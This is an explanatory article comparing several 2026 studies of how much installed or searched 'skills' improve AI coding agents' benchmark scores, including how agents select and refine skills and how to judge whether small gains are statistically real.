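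Fan and colleagues also ran the four models without the library in Claude Code and in Codex, which gave averages of 50.4% and 50.5%. Changing only the harness raised the average by about 5.5 points, nearly half as much as adding the skills. The version with skills still beat the better of the two harnesses in 26 of 28 comparisons, by about 6 points on average. Fan and colleagues conclude that the library, and not the harness alone, produces most of the improvement. The experiment can't fully settle this, because no run combined the library with Claude Code or Codex. Those harnesses may already supply some of what the skills teach, so the library could add less than 11.9 points there. It could also add more, as skills did in the developers' own harnesses in SkillsBench.

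### SWE-Skills-Bench: 0.3 points

The third study, *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), starts with the skills and builds tasks from them. It paired each of 98 public software-engineering skills from a marketplace with a real GitHub repository, fixed at one version. A model read each skill and wrote ten requirements that would exercise it, such as adding a feature or a set of tests to the repository. A model then turned the requirements' acceptance criteria into automatic tests.

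Four configurations attempted each of the 980 requirements once without the skill and once with it. These were GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, Kimi K2.6 in both Codex and Claude Code, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. Runs with the skill began with the loading command described earlier, so the agent couldn't overlook the skill. The score is the share of tests passed, with partial credit.

The average rose from 76.6% without the skill to 76.9% with it. Across the four configurations, the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.8. The two runs had identical test results in 69% of the 3,920 pairs. They differed by at least half of the tests in 240 pairs, with 122 in favour of the skill and 118 against. Han and colleagues ran each arm only once, so some of those large differences may just be chance variation between attempts.

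They then tested each skill separately. Four helped significantly, two did significant harm, and 92 had no detectable effect. At the 5% threshold, testing 98 useless skills could produce up to about five significant results by chance, so six is little more than chance could explain. Two of the six effects do look real, because they are large and have the same sign in all four configurations.

The first is a skill for Viper, a library that Go programs use to read their settings. It raised the score by 17.7 points. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only 20 without it. In the other runs without the skill, they often wrote their own settings code, which passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's. The second is a skill for asynchronous programming in Python. It lowered the score from 83.2% to 66.2%, and the score fell by at least 16 points in every configuration.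 This is a much clearer case of harm than any Li and colleagues name in the later edition of SkillsBench.

Transcripts from runs with another skill show how such damage can happen. A task asked for four workflow files in a folder called ci/, but the skill's template for such files put them in .github/workflows/ instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the template and failed 14 of the 16 tests, all of which it had passed without the skill. Han and colleagues found missing or misplaced files in a third of the with-skill runs that lost 50 points or more, and in none of the matching runs without skills. The result for the no-skill runs is nearly automatic, because a no-skill run has to pass at least half of its tests to be in this group, and it could hardly do that with its files in the wrong place.

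### Why the averages differ

One model, GPT-5.4 Mini, took part in all three studies, and its gains differ almost as widely as the averages do.

| Study | What the score measures | Average without and with skills | Gain (points) | GPT-5.4 Mini's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Tasks passed | 33.9% → 50.5% | 16.6 | 11.5 |
| Fan and colleagues | Quality, rated by an AI judge | 45.0% → 56.8% | 11.9 | 10.5 |
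| Han and colleagues | Share of tests passed | 76.6% → 76.9% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Kimi K2.6, which was in two of the studies, gained 20.6 points on SkillsBench, but on the software requirements it lost 0.3 in one harness and gained 0.6 in the other. So the choice of models can't explain much of the gap between 16.6 and 0.3. Agents overlooking the skills can't explain it either, because the study with the smallest gain was the one that forced the skills to load.

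The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. SkillsBench accepted tasks partly because skills made them easier. Han and colleagues had no such filter, and their agents started from a much higher baseline, which left less room to improve. But high baselines don't explain every case. Of the 92 skills with no detectable effect, 35 had baselines below 80%, and 20 of those changed the score by less than 2 points in either direction.

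The match between skill and task is harder to compare. It looks close in both studies, because in one the skill's author wrote the task and in the other a model wrote the tasks from the skill. But the studies differ in how much the agent knows without the skill. Han and colleagues' requirements list the files to change and the acceptance criteria, so the prompt may already contain much of what the agent would have learned from the skill. The flood task in SkillsBench evidently didn't specify the statistical method, since agents without the skill kept choosing the wrong one.

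The gain from a skill also depends on what the model already knows or does without being told. In the February edition, Li and colleagues suggested that skills help least where models have seen plenty of training data, and software engineering had the smallest gain of any domain, at 4.5 points. Han and colleagues tested a skill for Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed the tools it needed for testing in only four of ten tasks without the skill and in all ten with it, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three configurations installed the tools nearly every time without the skill, and it had no consistent effect on those configurations.

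However, the domain is only a rough guide to how much a skill helps. The most improved task in SkillsBench, which rose from 1.9% to 94.4%, is a software task about replaying a language model's cache. The gain seems to depend on whether the agent would have left out the step that the skill describes.

The scoring rules also widen the difference. In one failed SkillsBench run, the agent had to find how far an earthquake was from the edge of a tectonic plate. It passed seven of the eight tests but got the distance wrong, so the run counted as a complete failure. A skill that corrected the distance would have raised the score on that run by 100 points, compared with 12.5 under Han and colleagues' rules. Rescoring SkillsBench's runs by the share of tests passed would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring rules, without any new runs.

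Averaging the three results would be a mistake. A team that writes skills for its own recurring and unusual work should start from the SkillsBench figure and lower it somewhat to account for how the tasks were selected. A programmer who installs a popular public skill for a common library should expect a gain much closer to zero, and a small chance that the skill makes the agent worse.

### Models released since August 2026

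None of the three studies includes a model released since August 2026. The newest results come from the company Vals AI, which runs its own leaderboard for the benchmark by Li and colleagues. As of 19 November 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was first with 69.8%. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, had 61.6%, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, had 60.4%. All three models ran in OpenHands.

These are pass rates with skills, and subtracting a no-skill score from the original paper wouldn't reliably give the gain, because the two sets of runs don't agree closely enough. GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 66.5% of tasks with skills in Li and colleagues' runs and 62.6% in Vals AI's. Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands passed 54.1% and 59.2%, respectively. The results differ by 4 to 5 points in opposite directions for nominally the same configuration, and the average gain is only 16.6 points.

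An older model's pass rate without skills also can't substitute for the newer model's own. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the predecessor of the model now in first place, passed 27.5% of the tasks without skills and 44.7% with them. The newer version passed 69.8% with skills, which could mean that it uses skills much better or that it can now do many of the tasks without them.

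## How much of the gain is left when the agent must find skills itself?

Most of the gain disappears. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu and colleagues started with SkillsBench, where the right skills are already on the agent's computer, and removed that help in stages. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 20.0 points over its no-skill pass rate when told to load the curated skills, but 3.0 points when it had to search a public collection that didn't contain them. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, two open-weight models, ended slightly below their no-skill pass rates.

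### Six versions of the same 84 tasks

Liu and colleagues used 84 SkillsBench tasks, leaving out three with faulty environments or checkers, and ran each task three times in every arm. That makes 252 runs per arm for each model, so one run counts for 0.4 points. Each model ran in one harness (Claude in Claude Code, Kimi in Terminus-2, Qwen in Qwen Code) and did its own searching. The table shows Claude's results, ordered from the most help to the least.

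| What the agent has | What it must do for itself | Pass rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills and an instruction to load them all | Follow them | 55.4% | |
| Curated skills | Decide which to load | 51.2% | −4.2 |
| Curated skills mixed with public ones, five in all | Tell them apart | 43.5% | −7.7 |
| Search over 34,198 public skills plus the curated ones | Find them | 40.1% | −3.4 |
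| The same search with the curated skills removed | Make do with skills written for other purposes | 38.4% | −1.7 |
| No skills | Everything | 35.4% | −3.0 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to three difficulties. *Selection* means recognising that an available skill is worth opening, *retrieval* means finding it in a large collection, and *adaptation* means getting something useful from a skill not written for the task. Claude lost 11.9 points to selection, 3.4 to retrieval and 1.7 to adaptation. The remaining gain of 3.0 points amounts to seven or eight runs out of 252, which could be chance.

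The curated gain excludes the arm with forced loading, so Claude's is 15.8 points. Its registry gain is 4.7 points with the curated skills in the collection and 3.0 without them. Even when the right skills were available, the discovery loss was 11.1 points, or 70% of the curated gain.

The size of each loss depends on the order of the arms. Removing the curated skills lowered Claude's score by only 1.7 points, but by then skills were adding only 4.7 points, so little gain was left to lose. If Liu and colleagues had replaced the curated skills with public ones at the start, while still telling the agent to load everything, adaptation might have looked like the biggest problem.

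### Choosing among a handful of skills

The largest single loss came from adding a few skills to the curated ones. Liu and colleagues searched the public collection for each task and added skills until the task had five, so the extra ones were plausible. For the PDF form, the agent might see the right skill next to one about merging PDFs and another about extracting tables.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, counted 232 curated skills across the 87 tasks of the current SkillsBench, or 2.7 per task. If the earlier tasks were similar, Claude usually had two or three extra skills that it didn't need. Adding these lowered its score by more than twice as many points as the further step to searching 34,000 skills.

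Claude opened all the curated skills in 49% of runs when only those were installed, and in 31% when the extra ones were added.

Kimi and Qwen behaved differently from Claude. Kimi opened at least one curated skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude, and an instruction to open all of them barely changed its pass rate (38.5% with the instruction, 38.9% without). Liu and colleagues attribute Kimi's higher rate of opening skills to its harness. Qwen's pass rate fell from 41.2% to 31.6% when it had to decide which curated skills to load, then rose slightly to 33.7% with the extra skills. A harness that prompts the agent to open skills would probably help Qwen and Claude but not Kimi.

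### Sets of up to 100 skills

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, studied how agents select skills from larger sets. For each SkillsBench task they assembled between 5 and 100 skills, always including the right ones. The others were picked at random, chosen to be similar to the right ones, or chosen to be dissimilar.

The researchers ran three experiments on these sets. In the first, an embedding model ranked the skills by how closely they matched the task description. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI and GPT-5.4 in Codex named the skills they would use, without attempting the task. In the third, the same two agents carried out the task with the whole set available, and the researchers checked the logs to see which skills the agents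 had opened.

| Skills in the set | Ranker's top choice was right | Right skills among those the agents named | Right skills among those the agents opened | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.3% | 70.0% | 29.6% | 36.4% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 63.7% | 3.3% | 39.3% |

The ranker's accuracy depended more on how similar the skills were than on how many there were. Its top choice was right 93.2% of the time in a set of 100 padded with dissimilar skills, but only 70.5% of the time in a set of 5 padded with similar ones. Public registries contain many skills for the same popular jobs, so an agent searching one will often have to choose among similar skills.

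More surprisingly, the last two columns show that as the sets grew, a much smaller proportion of the skills the agents opened were the right ones, yet the agents passed about as many tasks. With 100 skills available, they still opened 54% to 74% of the right ones, depending on the agent and the kind of set, so they must often have opened dozens of wrong ones too. Jiang, Huang and colleagues conclude that opening exactly the right skill is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing, partly because a related skill can also help.

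This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that Claude lost 7.7 points when given a few distractors. The agents in the newer experiment may have had little of the gain from skills left to lose. Their smallest set had five skills, the size at which Claude had already lost about half its gain, and no arm had only the right skills or no skills at all. In Li and colleagues' runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same harness passed 36.0% of tasks without skills and 60.8% with curated ones. Jiang, Huang and colleagues' Gemini passed between 36% and 39% at every set size, close to the no-skill figure. The two experiments didn't use identical tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

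The pass rates also vary erratically. With random distractors, they rose from 31.8% in sets of 5 to 41.9% in sets of 100, and it's hard to see why adding 95 irrelevant skills would help. The experiment is good evidence that agents open skills indiscriminately when there are many of them, but weaker evidence that this does no harm.

### Searching the collection

Before running the six arms, Liu and colleagues compared five ways of searching their collection. They measured *recall*, the share of a task's curated skills that appeared in the results, averaged over the tasks. If a task has three curated skills and the top five results include two of them, its recall is 67%. Claude Opus 4.6 did the searching in all but the simplest method.

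| Search method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding search with the task description | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
| Agent with keyword search | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Agent with embedding search | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Agent with both, over names and descriptions | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Agent with both, over the full text as well | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

When the agent searched, it followed written instructions to split the task into parts, run several queries for each part, look through the results and rephrase queries that returned poor ones. This made a big difference. With embedding search in both cases, the agent found 63.1% of the curated skills in its top five, while a single query found 47.0%. Keyword search did badly even with an agent in charge, probably because a skill's author and a user describe the same job in different words. (In *SkillCenter*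 (2026), a library of skills tested in a separate experiment, skills found by keyword never did better than irrelevant ones.)

The combined search merges the two ranked lists. A skill at rank *r* on a list receives 0.5 ÷ (60 + *r*) from that list, and its score is the sum of the two amounts. This favors skills that both methods rank fairly high. For example, a skill ranked third on both lists scores 0.5/63 + 0.5/63 = 0.0159, while one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other scores 0.5/61 + 0.5/70 = 0.0153.

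At best, about a third of the curated skills were missing from the agent's five candidates. Letting it pick ten raised recall only from 65.5% to 68.3%. For most of the missing skills, either the agent's queries never returned them, or the agent saw them and didn't choose them even with ten picks.

The 65.5% figure may be slightly too high as a measure of how well agents find useful skills, because Liu and colleagues chose the weight of the full text by testing which value found the most curated skills for these same tasks. But it could instead be too low, because they counted only the curated skills as correct, so a public skill that does the same job counts as a miss.

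Kolluru (2026), in *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries*, got a similar result with a much smaller collection of 690 skills. A combined keyword and embedding search found the correct skill in the top five for 73.5% (±8 points) of 117 queries, which avoided repeating the skills' own wording. Kolluru also linked the skills in a graph, for instance when one is a prerequisite for another, so that a search could follow the links to skills it had missed. This didn't work because the links came from the same embeddings as the search. For 73% of the missed queries, no path through the graph led to the right skill.

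One alternative to searching is to put every skill's header into the context. In *Graph-of-Skills* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex attempted SkillsBench tasks with libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. With 200 skills, showing the agent the whole library still worked marginally better than searching it. With larger libraries, showing everything took 1.93 million tokens per task for 500 skills and 5.84 million for 2,000, while an embedding search took 1.1 to 1.2 million.

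Saving tokens doesn't guarantee better results. Another model in the same paper, MiniMax M2.7, scored 17.2% when given the whole library, 10.4% with embedding search, and 18.7% with a search that also returns the other skills a match depends on. An embedding search can find a form-filling skill but miss the form-reading skill that form-filling depends on.

### When nobody wrote a skill for the task

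In the last search condition, Liu and colleagues removed the curated skills from the collection. This affected Kimi and Qwen much more than Claude.

| Model | Told to load curated skills | Chooses among curated skills | Searches, curated skills included | Searches, curated skills removed | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 51.2% | 40.1% | 38.4% | 35.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.5% | 38.9% | 33.5% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
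| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.2% | 31.6% | 26.7% | 19.7% | 20.5% |

With the curated skills in the collection, Kimi kept 11.7 of the 17.1 points it had gained from them, and Qwen kept 6.2 of 11.1. Claude kept only 4.7 of 15.8. Without the curated skills, Kimi's score fell another 13.7 points and Qwen's another 7.0, which put both below their baselines. For these two models, the gain therefore depended almost entirely on having a purpose-built skill to find.

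One SkillsBench task shows why a public skill is a poor substitute for a curated one. The agent must find the days when rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. One of the task's curated skills explains how to download the water levels, another gives the web address of the official flood thresholds, and a third contains code for counting the flood days. Liu and colleagues say that together these come close to a step-by-step solution. A public skill written for general work with river data is unlikely to contain all three.

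GPT-5.4 also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the set of skills each model found covered its task. The sets Claude found averaged 4.01 when the collection included the curated skills and 3.49 when it didn't. A 4 means the skills cover most of the task with minor gaps, and a 3 means they miss significant parts. The public skills were usually relevant to the task, but the agent still had to work out much of it.

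Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills, while weaker ones waste effort following them. In the last arm, Claude opened a skill in 16% of runs, Kimi in 38% and Qwen in 55%, which fits this explanation. But Kimi finished only 2.0 points below its baseline (about five of 252 runs) and Qwen only 0.8 points below (about two runs), which is too little to show that the skills did harm. Each model also had its own harness and did its own searching, so the differences in loading rates may not be due to the models alone.

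Cheng and colleagues came closer to isolating adaptation, because their agents didn't have to search or choose. They took the 23 SkillsBench tasks that come with a single curated skill and looked for substitutes among 37,596 marketplace skills. A keyword search narrowed these to 200 per task, an embedding search cut the list to 50, and Claude Opus 4.6 read those in full and ranked them. In each run, they gave the agent one skill and instructed it in the prompt to use it.

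| Configuration | No skill | Curated skill | Top marketplace skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% |

GPT-5.5 kept 5.8 points of its 13.0-point gain with the marketplace skill, and DeepSeek kept 11.6 of 15.9. Both results are much better than Claude's in the last search arm and suggest that public skills contain more useful material than agents get out of them unaided. But each figure comes from only 69 runs, and the models are different. The no-skill arm also had no matching instruction, so some of the gain over the baseline may come from the prompt.

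Cheng and colleagues also ran the four marketplace skills ranked just below the top one. In 16 of the 69 combinations of task and configuration, at least one of them did better than the top-ranked skill. In one task, for example, the agent must clean up laboratory results recorded in mixed units. The top-ranked skill was a medical unit converter, but it needs to be given the original unit, and working that out is most of the task. The second-ranked skill included clinical ranges for spotting values in the wrong unit and instructions for dropping incomplete rows.

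They therefore tried ranking the candidate skills by what each one lets the agent do instead of by topic. Claude Opus 4.6 split each task into basic operations and judged whether a skill supported each one fully (1 point), partly (0.5), not at all (0) or in a way that broke the task's rules (−1). The skill's score is the average over all the operations. If a task has eight operations and a skill fully supports four, partly supports two and breaks the rules on one, it scores (4 + 1 − 1) ÷ 8 = 0.5.

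With the new ranking, the top skill's pass rate rose to 46.4% for GPT-5.5, 44.9% for DeepSeek and 20.3% for Qwen. DeepSeek did as well as it had with the curated skill. But each gain is only three or four more passing runs, and Cheng and colleagues devised the scoring after seeing how the candidates had done on the same 23 tasks. The idea is plausible but needs testing on new tasks.

### Rewriting skills before using them

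Liu and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost gain with two versions of *refinement*, in which the agent rewrites the skills it has found before using them.

In the general version, an agent improves each skill separately without seeing the task. It invents requests that the skill might help with, carries them out with and without the skill, compares the results and edits the skill. A registry could refine all its skills this way in advance, but 34,198 skills were too many for the experiment, so Liu and colleagues refined only the ones the agent had retrieved.

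In the task-specific version, the agent first reads the task and all the retrieved skills, then attempts the task in its real environment. It has no access to the checker, so it has to judge its own attempt. It then writes a new set of skills for this one task, keeping what worked, correcting what didn't and adding anything it had to find out. A new run attempts the task with these skills.

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on SkillsBench and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 programming and system-administration tasks that has no curated skills.

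| Model and tasks | No skills | Search | Search + general refinement | Search + task-specific refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 57.7% | 61.4% | 63.3% | 65.5% |
| Kimi, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.6% | 50.6% | Not run | 56.2% |
| Qwen, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 44.7% | 44.2% | 44.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude, SkillsBench, curated skills included | 35.4% | 40.1% | 42.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude, SkillsBench, curated skills removed | 35.4% | 38.4% | 37.4% | 37.9% |

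The paper's most encouraging result is Claude's improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 57.7% to 65.5%. Search alone accounts for 3.7 of the 7.8 points, and task-specific refinement for the other 4.1.

One of these tasks involves splitting a neural network's weights across several processors. Claude found two partly relevant skills but opened only one, and its program failed when it ran on more than one processor. During refinement, Claude combined the method for splitting the weights from one skill with a technique for passing gradients between processors from the other. With the merged skill, Claude passed every test.

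But part of the 4.1 points comes from the model's own work, because the refined arm gives it two attempts at the task. The rewritten skill can include anything the model learned on the first attempt, such as a missing library or an approach that failed, even if no public skill was involved. Dong and colleagues' memory rules are meant to prevent this. Dong and colleagues also require a skill to serve a whole class of problems, whereas Liu and colleagues instruct the agent to focus only on the current task. Separating the effect of the second attempt from that of the public skills would require another arm in which the agent attempts the task without any skills, writes notes, and tries again with those notes.

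The SkillsBench results give an indirect check on whether the extra attempt alone explains the gain from refinement. Claude got the same extra attempt whether or not the curated skills were in the collection, but it gained 8.1 points from refinement when they were and lost 0.5 when they weren't. If the extra attempt were enough by itself, it should have helped in both cases. So on these tasks, refinement seems to need good skills to start from, as Liu and colleagues conclude. There is no such check for Terminal-Bench 2.0, so we don't know how much of the 4.1-point gain there came from the public skills.

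Refinement can also lower an agent's score. On SkillsBench with the curated skills included, Kimi's score fell from 33.5% to 26.7% after task-specific refinement. Liu and colleagues suspect that Kimi misjudged which skills had helped. An agent that can't tell whether its attempt succeeded may discard good advice and keep bad advice.

The general version, which a registry could apply once for all its users, had smaller and less consistent effects. It raised Claude's pass rate by 1.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but lowered it by 1.0 on SkillsBench without the curated skills. The version that works better requires a full extra attempt at every task.

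### Fixed copies and live registries

None of these experiments involves searching a live registry. Liu and colleagues downloaded their collection beforehand and told the agent in the search instructions that it didn't need to install anything. Cheng and colleagues copied two marketplaces on 20 August 2026 and worked from the copies. In Dong and colleagues' planned experiment, the agent will choose from an installed library with the open internet blocked.

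Fixed copies of a skill registry make an experiment repeatable, but they go out of date quickly. ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw harness, grew to more than 10,700 skills within weeks of its launch, according to the *SoK* survey. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites counts of 15,082 and 73,193 skills for a single marketplace, taken a month apart.

The copies are also cleaner than the live registries. Cheng and colleagues started with 124,425 records and kept 30% of them after removing incomplete skills, skills with fewer than 100 downloads, skills not in English and duplicates. An agent on a live registry would have to deal with all of these and with malicious skills. But it could also find a recently published skill for exactly its problem.

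A search found no studies that measured the gain from live installs, though some may exist. The closest match was *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026). Some of its prompts instruct an agent to search ClawHub, rank the results by downloads and install the most relevant skills. However, it covers security, not whether the installed skills help the agent with other work.

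Measuring the gain on a live registry would be awkward because the collection would change between runs. Researchers would have to run all the arms at the same time, and nobody could repeat the experiment exactly. Benchmark skills are also public, and copies can end up in marketplaces. An agent searching freely could install the benchmark's own skill, and its registry gain would then include some of the curated gain. Cheng and colleagues excluded any marketplace skill that shared its text or source address with the curated one.

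## Is a gain of a few points real?

In a study by Liu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 3.0 points from searching public skills. That is about 8 extra passes in 252 runs, which chance could easily produce. The model gained 15.8 points from curated skills, which is too much for chance to be a plausible explanation. To tell the two cases apart, we need to estimate how much a gain would vary if somebody repeated the experiment.

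### Why every arm runs the same tasks

Pass rates vary much more between tasks than between arms. In SkillsBench, some tasks are passed by nearly every model and others by none, even with skills. If the no-skill arm ran 84 tasks and the registry arm ran a different 84, a slightly easier second set would look like a gain. Running the same tasks in both arms removes this difference in difficulty.

Suppose the scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.42, which is plausible when agents always pass or always fail most tasks. If each arm used a different set of 84 tasks, the 95% interval for the gain would be about ±12.7 points. If both arms used the same tasks, the interval would be roughly half as wide, as the calculation below shows.

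Two sources of uncertainty remain. A skill helps on some tasks and not on others, so a different set of 84 tasks would have given a different average gain. An agent can also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. With *N* tasks and *R* runs per task in each arm, the two sources combine as

variance of the average gain = (variance between tasks + variance between runs ÷ *R*) ÷ *N*

Doubling the number of tasks halves the whole expression, while doubling the number of runs halves only the second part. If the two parts in the brackets are 0.06 and 0.03 with three runs, the interval on 84 tasks is ±6.4 points. Doubling the runs to six would narrow it to ±5.9 points, while spending the same money on twice as many tasks would narrow it to ±4.5. Even with unlimited runs on the original 84 tasks, the interval would be ±5.2 points.

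Researchers who report only the variation between runs leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. *EvoWeb* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents build web applications over a series of requests. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.004 to about 0.025 on its grading scale across three full repeats, and the paper notes that this doesn't cover the choice of its 32 applications. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, treats the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 as a sample and finds that 24 of 25 pairs of neighbouring agents on the leaderboard are too close to tell apart.

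### The paired bootstrap

The usual way to put an interval on a gain is the *bootstrap*, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. It estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks by drawing new sets of tasks from the ones already tested. Dong and colleagues plan to use a paired version for SkillBuffBench:

1. Average the repeated runs, so that each task has one score in each arm.
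2. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement. Some tasks appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Average the scores of the drawn tasks in each arm, using the same draw for both, and subtract to get a gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 another 9,999 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 gains and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

This needs no new agent runs. The second step also treats all three runs of a task as one unit, because they aren't three independent pieces of evidence about skills in general.

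The bootstrap works badly with very few tasks, and SkillBuffBench's first version has only four, which allow just 35 different draws. Suppose the gains on them were 40, 10, 0 and −10 points, an average of 10. The bootstrap interval would run from −5 to +30 points. The older method based on Student's t distribution, which allows for the small sample, gives −24 to +44. If all four gains were positive, every draw would average above zero, so the bootstrap interval would always exclude zero. But a useless skill would raise the score on all four tasks in about one of every 16 experiments, ignoring ties. Dong and colleagues plan to test 44 combinations of harness and model.

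Dong and colleagues' graded scores help a little. A nearly correct run might count as 0.7 instead of a failure, so scores vary less between runs. But four research problems from two fields are still not a representative sample. Dong and colleagues say they will add tasks over time, and until they do, the four results are more useful read one by one.

### How many tasks would settle it

Liu and colleagues' averages don't show how much the gain varied from task to task, so an interval for the 3.0 points needs an assumption. If the standard deviation of the per-task differences is 0.30, where 1 is the difference between always failing and always passing, the standard error is 0.30 ÷ √84, or 3.3 points. The 95% interval is the gain ± 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.4 points either way, which runs from −3.4 to +9.4 points.

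Published intervals suggest that a standard deviation of 0.30 is reasonable. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested skills that their company's software writes automatically. They reported bootstrap intervals for benchmarks of 97 and 625 tasks, which imply standard deviations of about 0.23 to 0.34. Even with a standard deviation of 0.20, the interval for Claude's registry gain would be ±4.3 points and would still include zero.

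The same assumption shows how large an experiment would have to be. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, meaning that if the gain is real, the experiment will detect it four times out of five. The number of tasks required is

*N* = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ gain)²

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% interval, and 0.84, for the 80% power. For a gain of 3 points this is (2.8 × 0.30 ÷ 0.03)², or 784 tasks, more than nine times as many as Liu and colleagues had. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks.

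| Claude's gain | Tasks tested | Gain (points) | 95% interval, assuming 0.30 | Tasks needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills | 84 | 15.8 | 9.4 to 22.2 | 29 |
| Search, curated skills included | 84 | 4.7 | −1.7 to 11.1 | 320 |
| Search, curated skills removed | 84 | 3.0 | −3.4 to 9.4 | 784 |
| Task-specific rewriting, beyond search alone, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 4.1 | −2.1 to 10.3 | 420 |

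The first row is probably too optimistic. Curated skills greatly improve results on some tasks and don't change them on others, so their per-task differences should vary more. Even with a standard deviation of 0.45, the interval would be about ±9.6 points, and the curated gain would still be clearly above zero.

In Li and colleagues' SkillsBench results, a standard deviation of 0.30 gives a margin of error of ±6.3 points on 87 tasks. Most of the 18 gains from curated skills are well above that, but the smallest, 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is below it. All 18 configurations improved, which is better evidence than any single gain but weaker than 18 separate experiments, because every configuration ran the same 87 tasks. If those tasks happened to suit their skills unusually well, all 18 gains would be too high.

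### McNemar's test

When each task has a single pass or fail in each arm, there is a simpler check, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the tasks that one arm passed and the other failed. Here is an invented result for 84 tasks, in which the no-skill arm passes 30 and the registry arm passes 33:

| | Registry arm passed | Registry arm failed |
|---|---|---|
| **No-skill arm passed** | 25 | 5 |
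| **No-skill arm failed** | 8 | 46 |

The two arms have the same result on 71 tasks, so those tasks don't help show which arm is better. The other 13 split 8 to 5 in favor of the registry. If the skills made no difference, each of the 13 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. When the arms differ on more tasks, researchers can square the difference between the two counts and divide by their sum, which for these counts gives (8 − 5)² ÷ 13 = 0.69, and compare the result with 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

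A net gain of three tasks cannot reach that threshold. The strongest possible case is a split of 3 to 0, and three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. The smallest split that reaches the threshold is 6 to 0.

A researcher with three runs per task has to reduce them to one verdict, such as passing at least two of the three, which loses some information. Counting every pair of runs separately makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Chalef and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 5.5, at its low reasoning setting, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. Only the run with skills passed in 41 pairs, and only the run without them passed in 11. McNemar's test on those numbers would put the probability of so uneven a split arising by chance below 1 in 10,000. But the 441 pairs come from 49 scenarios, each with three variants and three trials.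 Chalef and colleagues resampled whole scenarios instead and got a gain of 6.8 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 13.6.

That interval narrowly excludes zero, but they tested nine configurations on AppWorld, so one interval could exclude zero by chance. After they widened the intervals to allow for this, Haiku's ran from −1.4 to 16.3, which includes zero. On a banking benchmark, all eight of their uncorrected intervals excluded zero, but only four gains remained significant after a similar correction, and a gain of 5.9 points was not among them.

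### Offering a skill and loading it

The gains so far measure the effect of *offering* skills, whether or not the agent opens one. In the registry arm, which gained 3.0 points, Claude loaded a skill in only 16.3% of runs. If offering skills affects a run only when Claude loads one, the whole gain comes from those runs, and the gain per loaded run is 3.0 ÷ 0.163, or about 18 points. The same calculation for the curated arm, where Claude loaded a skill in 62.2% of runs, gives 15.8 ÷ 0.622, or about 25 points.

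Dividing the gain by a small loading rate also magnifies the uncertainty. For public skills, the interval of −3.4 to +9.4 points becomes −21 to +58 points per loaded run, which is compatible with either serious harm or a very large benefit. The curated interval becomes 15 to 36 points. The estimates per loaded run suggest that public skills are nearly as useful as curated ones and that Claude's main problem is rarely opening them, but the interval for public skills is too wide to confirm either.

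The assumption may also be wrong, because the headers of installed skills are in the model's context even if it never opens the folders. A header could help by mentioning the right method or a library the agent would otherwise have missed, or it could hurt, as merely listing a tool did in Paturi and colleagues' experiment. Searching a collection also takes effort that the agent could have put into the task.

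Even if the assumption holds, the 18 and 25 points apply only to runs in which the agent chose to load a skill. It may do so when it's stuck or when the skill is an obvious match, so forcing it to load skills in the other runs might help less. Liu and colleagues' arm with forced loading allows a rough test. If every loaded run gained the same amount and agents always obeyed the instruction to load, the pass rate with forced loading would be the no-skill rate plus that gain.

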